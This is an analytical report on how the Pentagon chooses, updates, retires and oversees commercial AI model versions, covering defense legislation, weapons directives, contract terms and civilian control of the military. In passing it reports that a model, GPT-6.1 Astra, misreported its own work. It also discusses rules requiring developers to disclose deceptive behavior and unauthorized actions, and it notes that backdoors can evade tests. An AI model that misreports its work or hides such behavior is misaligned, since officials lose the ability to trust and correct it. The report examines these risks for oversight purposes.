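Military users may be affected in either way. Military Times reports that ChatGPT Mil gives staff chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, so it resembles the consumer product. The model version it uses is not public, nor is any date until which OpenAI must keep that version available. Software such as Maven depends on a model more like an API customer's software does. If OpenAI applied its commercial practice to both, staff on GenAI.mil would probably lose an old version first, and Maven's programmers would have longer to prepare.

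No special retirement terms for the Pentagon are public, from OpenAI or any other developer, so its treatment can't be compared with that of commercial customers. The NSA may have kept earlier versions of Mythos under "prior arrangements", which suggests that some government customers have separate terms, but this comes from one anonymous source and concerns access during a suspension, not retirement. Retirement matters less at first when a fixed copy of the model runs on a closed network, as Claude Gov's did, if the contract lets the military keep using it.

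When access to Fable 5 ended without notice on June 12, developers found automated tasks frozen halfway through, and companies rushed to substitute other models, Axios reported. An office with three months' notice that a version will be retired can test a successor first. A retirement date in a contract would give military users that time when a developer retires a model, but it would not have protected them from the June directive.

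### Restraint or rationing

| Model, 2026 | What happened | Who decided | Defense users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Access for selected organizations | Anthropic | NSA had access |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Suspended for all customers | The government, through an order to Anthropic | Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6, June | Preview for selected partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | Not public |
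| GPT-6 Astra, September | Advanced cyber functions for testers | OpenAI | Some US government access; agencies not named |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Training and tool use paused | OpenAI | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release cancelled | OpenAI | Not public |
| GPT-5.5 | Retired from some products, kept in the API | OpenAI | Not public |

These decisions can be read as developers holding back versions that an impatient buyer might have accepted. Hegseth had told officials to field new models quickly and had ranked delay as more dangerous than imperfect alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this reading well because its faults would have harmed a military user as much as anyone else, and OpenAI was better placed to find them than a customer with a month for testing.

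Emil Michael fought Anthropic over its limits on military use, but he also wanted developers to be careful about releasing models. Speaking in June about models such as Mythos, he said that companies have a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" (Stassis 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He was worried about "cyber weapons" reaching the wrong people. The two positions are compatible, since he wanted companies to restrict what the public could get and not what the Pentagon could do.

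The other interpretation is that private companies are rationing a military capability. This fits Mythos and Astra's cyber functions better, because those models worked and the companies were deciding whom to trust with them. A federal agency that wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber had to pass OpenAI's vetting. Safety was not the only consideration, because OpenAI also profits from the customers it approves. It regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

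Having several suppliers helps less here than it does with routine work. When Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their best cyber models, a military unit without access to one company's model can't simply switch to the other's. It has to wait, use a weaker model or persuade a company to give it access.

Still, the public record contains no case from 2026 in which a developer refused the US military a version that it was giving to others. The NSA had Mythos within weeks of its launch, and some part of the government had full access to Astra. But officials had no right to that access, which depended on a company's program. When Project Glasswing could no longer provide Mythos 5, the NSA's red teams had no authority of their own to obtain it.

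The Fable 5 suspension doesn't fit either reading, because the government caused it. Officials cut off customers around the world with one letter and restored access only after the developer had changed the model's safeguards. They have much less power to make a developer supply or release a model. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but he did not try it, and no official is known to have made a developer release a version it wanted to withhold.

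## What Congress and defense rules require when a model version changes

The fiscal 2026 defense policy act is the main statute on how the Pentagon must check the AI models it uses. It requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not to repeat the assessment when a developer replaces the model version inside one. The Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons are stricter and name the senior officials who must approve a system, but they cover few uses of commercial models. In mid-November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 act, whose drafts come closer to a rule for changed models.

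### The fiscal 2026 act

Section 1533 of the act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to create a team that will write a single framework for assessing AI models. The head of CDAO leads the team, with members from the services, the combatant commands and the Pentagon's technology and acquisition offices. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security and the "time periods for validating" models, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025).

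Those time periods are the closest the section comes to a rule on updates. The team could decide that a validation expires after a year, or as soon as a developer supplies new weights, but Congress required neither.

The deadlines are also long compared with the time between model releases. The team has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework, and the secretary has until January 1, 2028 to use it to assess all major AI systems. If OpenAI kept to its 2026 average of one top model every 64 days, it would release about a dozen top models between the day the act became law and the last deadline. An assessment from 2027 could easily describe a model that the military no longer uses.

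Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum level of performance and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. They also criticize the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool for 40 specialists would not qualify, although its mistakes could kill people. They acknowledge that Congress had some reason to be vague, because a standard in a statute can soon become outdated and is hard to change.

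Elected civilians mostly receive information under section 1533. The secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days of each milestone, but the committees do not vote on the framework or any model. A senator who learned at a briefing that the Pentagon had replaced a model without testing it could ask questions, hold a hearing or propose a law.

In section 1532, Congress itself barred the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or countries including China and Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The secretary can make exceptions for research and some national security work. Because the ban depends on where a model comes from, it applies to every version, including improved ones.

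The act also required the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI within 180 days and report on it by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The act created a steering committee on advanced AI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly lead the committee, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may leave the work to subordinates, since Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own.

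The rules for intelligence agencies are better suited to models that change. Lawfare reports that section 6602 requires each agency to track the efficacy, safety and lawfulness of the AI systems it buys or builds. This should cover the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. Ongoing tracking gives an agency a reason to re-examine a system after an update, which a requirement to complete a single assessment does not.

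### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Before formal development of such a weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. Before the military uses it in operations, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The Senate confirms all four officials, and all but the vice chairman are civilians.

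The directive also requires new testing when a weapon changes after it enters service, including when machine learning alters how it operates. Testers have to confirm that the safety features still work. A new model version in an autonomous weapon would therefore need new tests. It would not necessarily need three new signatures, because the approvals that Basumallik and colleagues describe come before development and before deployment, and apply to the weapon rather than to each version of its software.

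The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days and give the waiver's reasons and expected duration. Members of Congress might therefore not learn of a waiver until after the military has used the weapon. Earlier acts require annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and a briefing after any change to the directive.

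Even where the directive applies, its main requirement leaves officials considerable discretion. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has explained that this does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

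The directive also applies only to weapon systems. If Maven suggests targets and an officer then orders a strike with an ordinary missile, the choice of model may affect who dies, but the model is not part of an autonomous weapon. Replacing it would therefore not normally involve the under secretaries. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in Maven was such a case, and public accounts of it don't mention a review under the directive.

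### Who tests a changed model

The Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. It is independent of the officials who want to buy those systems. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

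The effect on AI testing is hard to measure, because the services run most tests themselves and the office mainly sets standards and oversees large programs. But the office also wrote the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, and the services disagree about how to apply such standards. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant explains that each service decides how much evidence is enough, including how large a sample testers need and which attacks they should simulate. A smaller office has fewer people to settle these differences or to notice when a service tests too little.

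Duplicated testing also takes time. According to Courtney, if the Air Force certified a model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, the Navy would evaluate it from scratch before using it on ship turbines. If three services each evaluated six updates a year from one developer, they would conduct 18 evaluations instead of six. Some repetition is reasonable, since a model can work well on engines and badly on turbines, but the services could share the parts of an evaluation that don't depend on the task.

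The manual requires government test data to be independent of the data the contractor used for training, so that a model can't do well merely by having seen the answers. This rule is especially useful when a version changes, since a new version may appear to improve only because it was trained on questions that leaked. Developers of commercial models collect training text from much of the internet, so officials would have to write new questions or keep old ones secret, and replace any that leak.

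Courtney says authorization to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months, which he considers too slow for Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. Google's update to GenAI.mil took about eight weeks, so an existing supplier can move faster than that. The board Hegseth created to remove obstacles can speed up individual cases, but Courtney argues it acts only after a problem arises. He proposes a permanent certification process with several levels of assurance, so that one military service can accept a model another has already tested.

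### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The House and Senate drafts would both go further than the 2026 act in addressing models that change in service. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the text that the committee's cyber subcommittee published in May. Section 1512 would write the 30-day target into law as an objective for GenAI.mil and similar department-wide platforms. It would also require a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status. Officials could then determine which model a user had on a given day, information that is often missing from the Pentagon's public announcements.

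Congress would receive an annual report on progress toward the 30-day objective. CDAO would measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update a system, but the section does not require a count of the versions officials rejected or the faults they found. Legislators therefore could not judge the quality of the updates from this report alone.

Section 1513 of the House text would require the Pentagon to revise directive 3000.09 within a year. The revised directive would extend to AI that materially influences decisions about using force, including planning and developing target lists, so it should cover the Maven example. It would have to include procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". This is the closest either draft comes to a rule for new model versions, but it concerns fielding a changed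 model quickly, and the Pentagon would decide which changes are material.

Under section 1501, the Pentagon would have to record incidents in which AI causes unintended harm or operates outside approved limits. For some incidents, officials would need to confirm that a fix was in place before anyone continued using the system. That would give them clear grounds to stop a faulty update, but only after it had caused trouble or nearly done so.

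The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require operators to be able to intervene in or stop a system. It would also make the test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The administration wants to cut that office's budget. The draft bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

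Most of this comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's draft. The draft also contains parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills in the months after the dispute with Anthropic.

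The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would bring senior officials closest to the choice of a model. It covers "high-consequence" uses such as support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations. An official at or above the level of under secretary would have to certify in writing that each such application had passed realistic tests and had fallback procedures. The secretary would have to notify Congress 15 days before the military first used a new category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

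Congress would not necessarily hear about later versions. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT in an existing targeting tool, it would not have to notify Congress again, because the category would be the same. The bill also doesn't specify whether changing the model in an approved application makes it a new application that needs another signature.

Gillibrand's proposal would, however, require developers to report problems they discover themselves. A company would have seven days to disclose newly discovered deceptive behavior or unauthorized actions by a model if they posed a significant risk. It would have 72 hours to report tampering with training data, filters or the update mechanism. If OpenAI had already supplied GPT-6.1 Astra to the Pentagon when it found that the model misreported its own work, the proposal might have required it to tell officials within a week. Developers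 would not have to report ordinary updates that they approved themselves.

None of these proposals was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defense policy bill 216 to 212 on July 22. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on July 14, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the defense policy and spending bills at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

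Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027. Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers on November 3, would then start again. Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so much of its AI text would probably return. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, has promised more oversight of contracts with private companies. He could ask for the update terms that remain secret without waiting for a new law.

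### Procurement rules

The executive branch also has general rules for buying AI, but they apply least to the military's most sensitive work. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, for example by securing the right to move data and models elsewhere. It also encourages contract terms that require sellers to give notice before adding new AI features. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, which include classified military networks. The General Services Administration's proposed AI clause is meant for that agency's own purchasing contracts, not for the Pentagon's separate agreements with developers.

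The president has given more direct orders on national security purchases. On June 5, 2026, he told Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement procedures within 120 days so they could quickly add the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. With that order, an elected official set policy on both speed and supplier dependence. It is unclear how the revision fits with the assessment framework that Congress ordered, which is due eight months after the president's deadline.

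The Pentagon's August 2025 guide on intellectual property is only advice, so a contract that leaves out the right to upgrade an AI system without the original contractor is still valid. But officials can cite the guide when asking for either a copy of a version's weights or a promise to keep that version running, neither of which Congress or the budget office requires on classified networks.

### Freezing a version by contract

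A contract could bar the developer from replacing a version until an official has accepted the next one. This would let officials decide on updates and delay the old version's retirement, but the developer would still decide what to train and release. The clause would matter most on the developer's own servers, where the company can otherwise change the model within minutes. Officials can already refuse to install a new version on a closed network, so there the clause would mainly keep the old one licensed and supported.

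The contract has to specify what it freezes. If the freeze covers only the weights, the developer can still change the model's answers through a filter or a standing instruction, but if it covers those too, the developer can't promptly block a newly discovered jailbreak. One compromise would let the developer make urgent security changes immediately, as long as it tells officials what it changed and restores the previous settings on request. Officials and the developer might still disagree about which changes are urgent.

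How much capability an office gives up by keeping an old version depends on how fast officials test new ones. An office that took six months to accept each successor would typically be two or three OpenAI releases behind. Staying on an old version can also cost more. According to OpenAI, a customer who stayed on GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.6 came out would have paid about twice as much for similar results. A developer would probably also charge extra to reserve computers and staff for a version that most customers have left.

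A freeze also requires people who can evaluate the new model. Without them, a busy office will receive every update untested if its contract treats an unanswered update request as acceptance, or may keep an increasingly outdated model if the contract treats it as refusal.

Officials would also need the clause to stay in force during a dispute. Ordinary federal contracts require a supplier to "proceed diligently" with the work until the parties resolve their disagreement, according to Business Law Today. Other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used for the four awards of 2025, contain that duty only if the parties write it in. Without that duty, a developer might withdraw the frozen version and argue later about damages.

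### Weights in government hands

The government gains more control if it holds the weights, either under license from a developer or from an open-weight model such as Nvidia's.

| Decision | Freeze clause | Licensed weights on government computers | Open-weight model on government computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer; officials may fine-tune if the license allows it | Developer; officials may fine-tune under most licenses |
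| Release | Developer | Developer | Developer, but it can't recall published copies |
| Admission to a network | Officials | Officials | Officials |
| Update | Officials, from what the developer offers | Officials | Officials |
| Retirement or removal | Officials, while the contract lasts | Officials, within the license | Officials |

The military has had trouble maintaining aircraft and vehicles when it lacked such rights. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force could not change their maintenance plans for some systems, including the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 fighter, because they lacked the technical data. Business Law Today adds that the right to operate and maintain equipment does not usually include the right to upgrade it. Similarly, a license to run a model may not include the right to fine-tune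 it.

Developers of closed models have strong reasons to refuse to hand over their weights. Weights are among their most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying. A developer would also have to trust the Pentagon to respect the license. Roland Trope argues in Business Law Today that the Pentagon undermined its own intellectual property strategy when it threatened Anthropic. A company that watched that dispute may prefer to keep its weights, even if that means losing a contract.

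The Pentagon can avoid this negotiation by using open-weight models, and its agreements of May 2026 included two companies that favor them, Nvidia and Reflection. Roslyn Layton argues in a Federal News Network commentary that the government can inspect such models, test them for bias and make sure they follow the rules of engagement. She is right that staff can test them freely and set their own filters. But staff cannot find everything a developer trained into a model just by having its weights, and an adversary can download the same file and practice attacks on it for months.

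The Pentagon also has fairly few open-weight models to choose from. Layton notes that Chinese open models are spreading because they are affordable and easy to customize, but section 1532 rules them out for most military work. Reflection had not publicly released a model when it joined the May agreements. If only a few American companies publish strong models, the Pentagon still depends on their decisions for its next version, even though nobody can take away the one it has.

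Running the models takes a lot of computing. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a $350 billion special budget bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. But the budget plan that the House adopted in July allows its armed services committee to add only $60 billion in such a bill, Greenberg Traurig reports, and the AI request alone would use about three-quarters of that. Not all of the money would go to running language models, so the request is only a rough guide to what running them would cost.

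Officials who hold the weights must also do work the developer would otherwise do. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, government staff have to write a filter or fine-tune the model, and check that the fix hasn't changed its other answers. Fine-tuning a model for a particular service requires suitable data, and Courtney points out that the services label and store their data differently. A team adapting a Navy model for the Army might spend months preparing data before training could start.

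Because of these drawbacks, government-held weights best suit stable tasks where an interruption would be dangerous, such as sorting sensor reports on a network that may lose its outside connection. They suit cyber defense poorly, because attackers can use newer models against an old one. For most office work, a freeze clause with a few months' notice would give the military enough time to test the replacement without having to run the model itself.

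## Is choosing a model version like appointing an officer?

The developers' part in choosing model versions costs civilians something like their power over officers only if the following argument works:

1. Civilians control the military partly by choosing and removing the people to whom they delegate judgment.
2. AI models now do some of the work that used to require those people's judgment.
3. How a model does this work depends on how its developer trained that version.
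4. Developers make most of the decisions about which versions exist and how long they last.
5. Civilians have therefore lost part of their control over the military.

Most of these statements are roughly true, but the conclusion follows only in a weaker form.

### What civilians gain by choosing officers

The Senate's role in appointments is supposed to do more than produce competent officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has said that Senate consent should restrain a president who abuses the power to appoint, encourage careful choices, and show the public who is responsible for a bad appointment or for rejecting a good candidate. Senators can also use confirmation hearings to press nominees for commitments about their future conduct.

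A model version goes through no similar process. Its developer can promise that it will behave in a certain way, but the developer's executives haven't answered senators' questions at a confirmation hearing, and training is too imprecise for them to guarantee that behavior.

One objection is that officers, too, are mostly chosen by other officers. Boards draw up the promotion lists and civilians usually approve them whole, so civilians may choose a Navy captain about as indirectly as an official chooses among the models on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, case law also suggests that third parties may help vet and select candidates if the person with the power to appoint makes the final decision. By that standard, a developer takes no power away from civilians when it offers versions to an official who can reject them all.

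The objection makes the benchmark more modest, but a promotion board is still part of the government. A developer's staff work for a company and train a model mainly for civilian customers. Civilian leaders can influence what a board looks for before it meets, but they judge a commercial model mostly after the developer has finished it.

### How much judgment models have taken over

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, call the Pentagon's AI systems "epistemic actors", meaning that the systems determine which data count, which patterns get priority and which options a commander sees. Both work at the Pentagon's National Defense University, but the views in the paper are their own.

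Their description fits some uses much better than others. Ranking possible targets takes far more of an officer's judgment than filling in a travel form does, because a commander who has time to examine only 20 of 50 candidates will probably never look at the 30 ranked lowest.

Shyam Sankar of Palantir claims that one person using its Maven system can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, which is about 14 seconds per strike. The same work used to take 50 people two weeks, or about four hours of one person's time per strike if each worked 80 hours. Planning a strike is not the same as approving it, but nobody can reconsider the evidence for a target in 14 seconds. If the figures are even roughly right, the planner has to trust the software for most of the strikes.

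The model's training is only one influence on that list. Staff also choose the data, write the prompts and decide how many options to display. Junior officers, sergeants and civilian analysts used to do much of the work that models now do, and elected civilians never had much say in who those people were. Civilians therefore used orders and supervision to control most of the judgment that models have taken over, and controlled it only indirectly by choosing personnel.

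Annett and Giordano recommend that military doctrine specify where AI informs a decision and state that commanders remain responsible for the result. This would make it clear whom to blame, but it would not give commanders a better way to check a recommendation before acting on it.

### Whose judgment a trained model reflects

Two versions can give different advice on the same evidence because their developers rewarded different answers in training. They can also differ in honesty, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra did, even though the same company trained both. Officers differ in these ways too, but the services run much of an officer's professional education under civilian oversight, whereas no official designs the training of a commercial model.

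That example also shows how limited a developer's control can be, since OpenAI presumably didn't want a model that misreported its own work. When civilians lose influence over how a model makes judgments, the company that trained it doesn't necessarily gain that influence.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies principal-agent theory, which Peter Feaver used to study relations between civilians and soldiers, to public agencies that use AI. Drawing on earlier work, it argues that an agent with far more expertise than its principal becomes hard to monitor or override. In the Pentagon's case, this applies both to officials and the developer, who knows more about the model than they do, and to the developer and the model, which the developer can't fully predict.

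### The power to refuse a version

Officials can keep a version off a military network or remove it later. Judge Rita Lin relied on this in her March 2026 order, writing that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*. In principle she is right, because a supplier does not command a customer who can drop its product.

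Refusing is harder in practice. Removing Claude took more than six months because the Pentagon had no approved substitute ready. Officials also need to know what is wrong with a version before they can reject it and, as the government's lawyers argued, faults are harder to find in a model than in hardware.

Officials who refuse a model version do not necessarily get the one they want, but a president who rejects a promotion list also has to wait for another one that he cannot write himself. In this respect, the power to refuse a model is closer to the power over most officers than it first appears. The larger difference is in the evidence, since a candidate for Navy captain has around two decades of evaluations on file, while a new model version may have a few weeks of test results.

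Models can be tested more thoroughly than officers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could let overseers check whether a system pursues the right objectives by appropriate means, whereas oversight of human staff often checks only whether they followed procedure. An examiner can give a model 10,000 cases overnight, then change one detail in each and run them all again, which no promotion board can do with a commander. But the article calls the technology nascent, and a backdoor could still escape such tests.

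### The legal test for an office

A lawyer could object that the comparison fails because a model holds no office. The Supreme Court developed the relevant test in two cases. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it considered the Federal Election Commission, to which members of Congress had appointed several commissioners. The Court held that such a commission could collect and publish information about elections, since a congressional committee could do the same. But the commission could not write rules, decide which candidates qualified for public funds or sue people to enforce the law. Those powers were "significant authority", which only officers appointed as the Constitution requires may exercise.

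*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned an administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, an official who hears cases within the agency. According to the Cato Institute, the agency's staff, not its commissioners, had selected him. The Court held that he was an officer and that his appointment was therefore invalid. He was an officer because he held a career position created by statute and could take evidence and issue decisions with findings and remedies. It didn't matter that the commissioners could make the final decision.

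The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, reduces these cases to two conditions. An officer must hold a continuing position in the federal government and exercise significant authority under federal law.

A model version has no such position, because no statute creates a post for it with duties and a salary. Its developer is outside the government too, since the Office of Legal Counsel counts a corporation as part of the government only if the government created and controls it. Two older cases involve work closer to what a model does. In 1879 the Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners when an official asked him to was not an officer, and in 1890 it held the same of a merchant whom a customs collector had picked to value particular goods. The parallel isn't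 perfect, because both men worked only occasionally and a model may answer questions all day.

A model also lacks significant authority as long as an officer makes the decision. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, federal employees who merely assist a superior officer don't need an appointment under the Clause. In *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, Gelblum argues the same about anyone who acts only as the agent of a properly appointed officer. Even the official who chooses the model may not need such an appointment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the power to award contracts is significant authority.

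So nobody could plausibly claim that the Senate must confirm GPT-6 Astra. The argument about civilian control doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns who influences military judgment, and someone without an office can influence it a great deal. The Justice Department has itself rejected a purely formal view of who counts as an officer. In 2007 it wrote that Congress could not avoid the Appointments Clause by hiring a contractor instead of an attorney general to supervise the department.

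Courts apply a different rule to private companies that help carry out federal law. The company must be subordinate to an agency that can approve, reject or change what it does. Mascott (2022) describes a looser arrangement under an 1836 law, in which private experts' factual findings bound the head of the patent office when he denied a patent. She also asks whether some core government authority can never go to private actors. An officer who can reject a model's recommendation satisfies the courts' rule, even if the officer has only 14 seconds to do so.

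### The F-35 upgrade that the Pentagon refused

Companies controlled important military software long before language models existed, so perhaps nothing has changed. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is a good test of this objection because the Pentagon refused to accept one of its upgrades for a year. That upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that the jet needs for later improvements, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

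TR-3 was due in April 2023. When it wasn't ready, the program office announced that it would not formally accept new jets with TR-3 hardware until it had validated their combat capability, according to Rosenberg's *DoD to halt accepting F-35s equipped with Technical Refresh-3*. The office kept accepting jets with the previous version but began refusing TR-3 jets in July 2023. By the following May, Lockheed was running out of places to park them, and the program was still trying to fix bugs that forced pilots to reboot in midair, according to Defense One's *F-35s are piling up on Lockheed tarmacs* (2024).

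The Pentagon ended the refusal in July 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) explains that it gave in to operational pressure and took jets whose software was good enough only for training. As many as 124 jets may have been waiting by then. Officials still withheld about $5 million per aircraft and tied partial release of the money to tests, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise*, and Lockheed forfeited $60 million in fees. Defense One (2025) reported that program officials expected the first combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years late.

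Officials therefore had real power to refuse, and they used it even though no other company makes the F-35. Refusing gave them money and time but not working software, and they eventually gave in because they needed aircraft. Officials who reject a model version are in a similar position, except that they can turn to another developer.

| | Navy captain | F-35 upgrade | Commercial model version |
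|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is wanted | The service secretary, through guidance to the board | The Pentagon | The developer, for all its customers |
| Evidence at the time of choice | About two decades of evaluations | Flight tests and known faults | Usually weeks of tests |
| What officials can do after refusing | Wait for another list | Wait for Lockheed | Keep the old version or use another company's |

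The cases differ in other ways that make models harder to control. The Pentagon could measure TR-3 against what it had ordered, but it wrote no specification for GPT-5.5. A pilot notices when a computer restarts in flight, whereas an analyst may not notice that a new version ranks options slightly differently. A developer may also reconsider whether the Pentagon should have a model, whereas Lockheed was only late with its upgrade.

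The Pentagon also had far more financial power over Lockheed. The $5 million it held back on a single jet was more than twice what it initially committed to Google or OpenAI under their 2025 agreements. Even so, all 110 F-35s Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, according to GAO. The average the year before was 61 days.

The precedent shows that the military has long depended on contractors' software, but not that civilians were in full control before. It also doesn't involve software that advises on open-ended questions across the whole force.

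### One update, every staff

Suppose 40 headquarters use the same model version for advice on whether unclear radar contacts are hostile. The Pentagon installs an update that has passed its security checks and scored well on general tests. The new version recommends waiting for more evidence in 20 percent of unclear cases, down from 30 percent. Each answer still comes with sensible reasons, so no commander sees anything wrong.

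If 40 headquarters each have ten unclear cases a week, the old version would recommend waiting in 120 of those 400 cases and the new version in 80. By Saturday, all 40 staffs would be getting more aggressive advice, though nobody had ordered a more aggressive policy.

A new commander, by contrast, changes the advice at only one headquarters, and people there would notice that it now differed from its neighbors'. To change the advice at all 40 headquarters at once, a senior leader would normally have to issue new doctrine or rules of engagement, sign them and answer for them. A model update can therefore be more like a change of policy than an appointment, but the official who approved it may have known only that it was secure and scored well on tests.

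A shared version also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose each headquarters relies on an officer who has an independent 5 percent chance of misreading a certain radar pattern. On average, two of the 40 headquarters would get bad advice, and the other 38 might correct them. If all 40 instead rely on the same model, and there is a 5 percent chance that training has left it unable to read the pattern, then there is a 95 percent chance that no headquarters gets bad advice and a 5 percent chance that they all do. The average is still two, but if the model fails, no headquarters has better advice with which to correct the others.

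Reality would be less extreme, because officers who learned the same doctrine also make some of the same mistakes, commanders can overrule a model, and networks don't all receive an update on the same night. Uniformity can also make mistakes faster to fix. If officials have kept the old version, they can restore it everywhere within days, which is faster than anyone could retrain 40 staffs.

The change in this example would also be easy for testers to find if they looked for it. In a test with 1,000 unclear cases, the old version would recommend waiting about 300 times and the new one about 200, a gap far too large to be chance. Civilian leaders who saw the result could decide whether they wanted more aggressive advice. If they knowingly chose it, they would have kept control, even if the choice was a bad one.

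The original argument's conclusion is therefore too broad. Civilians have lost some influence over selection, but only for the military judgment that has moved to models, and they never selected most of the people who used to do that work. They can still remove a model, though slowly, and they can examine it more thoroughly than they could examine any officer if they fund the testing. They lose the most influence when many staffs rely on one version, its advice is hard to check, and no official has compared it with the previous version.

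### Whether a supplier may refuse a use

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about the narrower question of whether a developer may forbid some lawful military uses of its model. President Trump wrote that the country would never let a company he called radical left and woke dictate how its military fights, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. Emil Michael said the military's rules and policies can't be "in the hands of one private company".

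The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, developed the same position. Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026) says in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that control of operations can't depend on "a private permission structure". The institute believes a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

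This case is strongest on accountability, because voters can replace a president but not a company's chief executive. The word "veto", though, covers very different acts. Officials can still buy elsewhere if a company excludes a use before it signs a contract, but they may have no alternative if a model refuses in the middle of an operation or a company cuts off access. The institute's argument is much stronger against these interruptions than against a contract term that everyone can read in advance.

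Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it has the "prerogative" to choose contractors who share its vision. He claimed only the right to leave two uses out of Anthropic's contract, and said the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit them ad hoc. The government disputed this. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

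The disagreement matters because Anthropic's role depends on whether it sets fixed terms or approves exceptions case by case. With fixed terms, it is a seller that offers some services and not others. If commanders had to call its executives for exceptions, as Michael says the company proposed in December 2025, those executives would take part in operational decisions without holding any public post.

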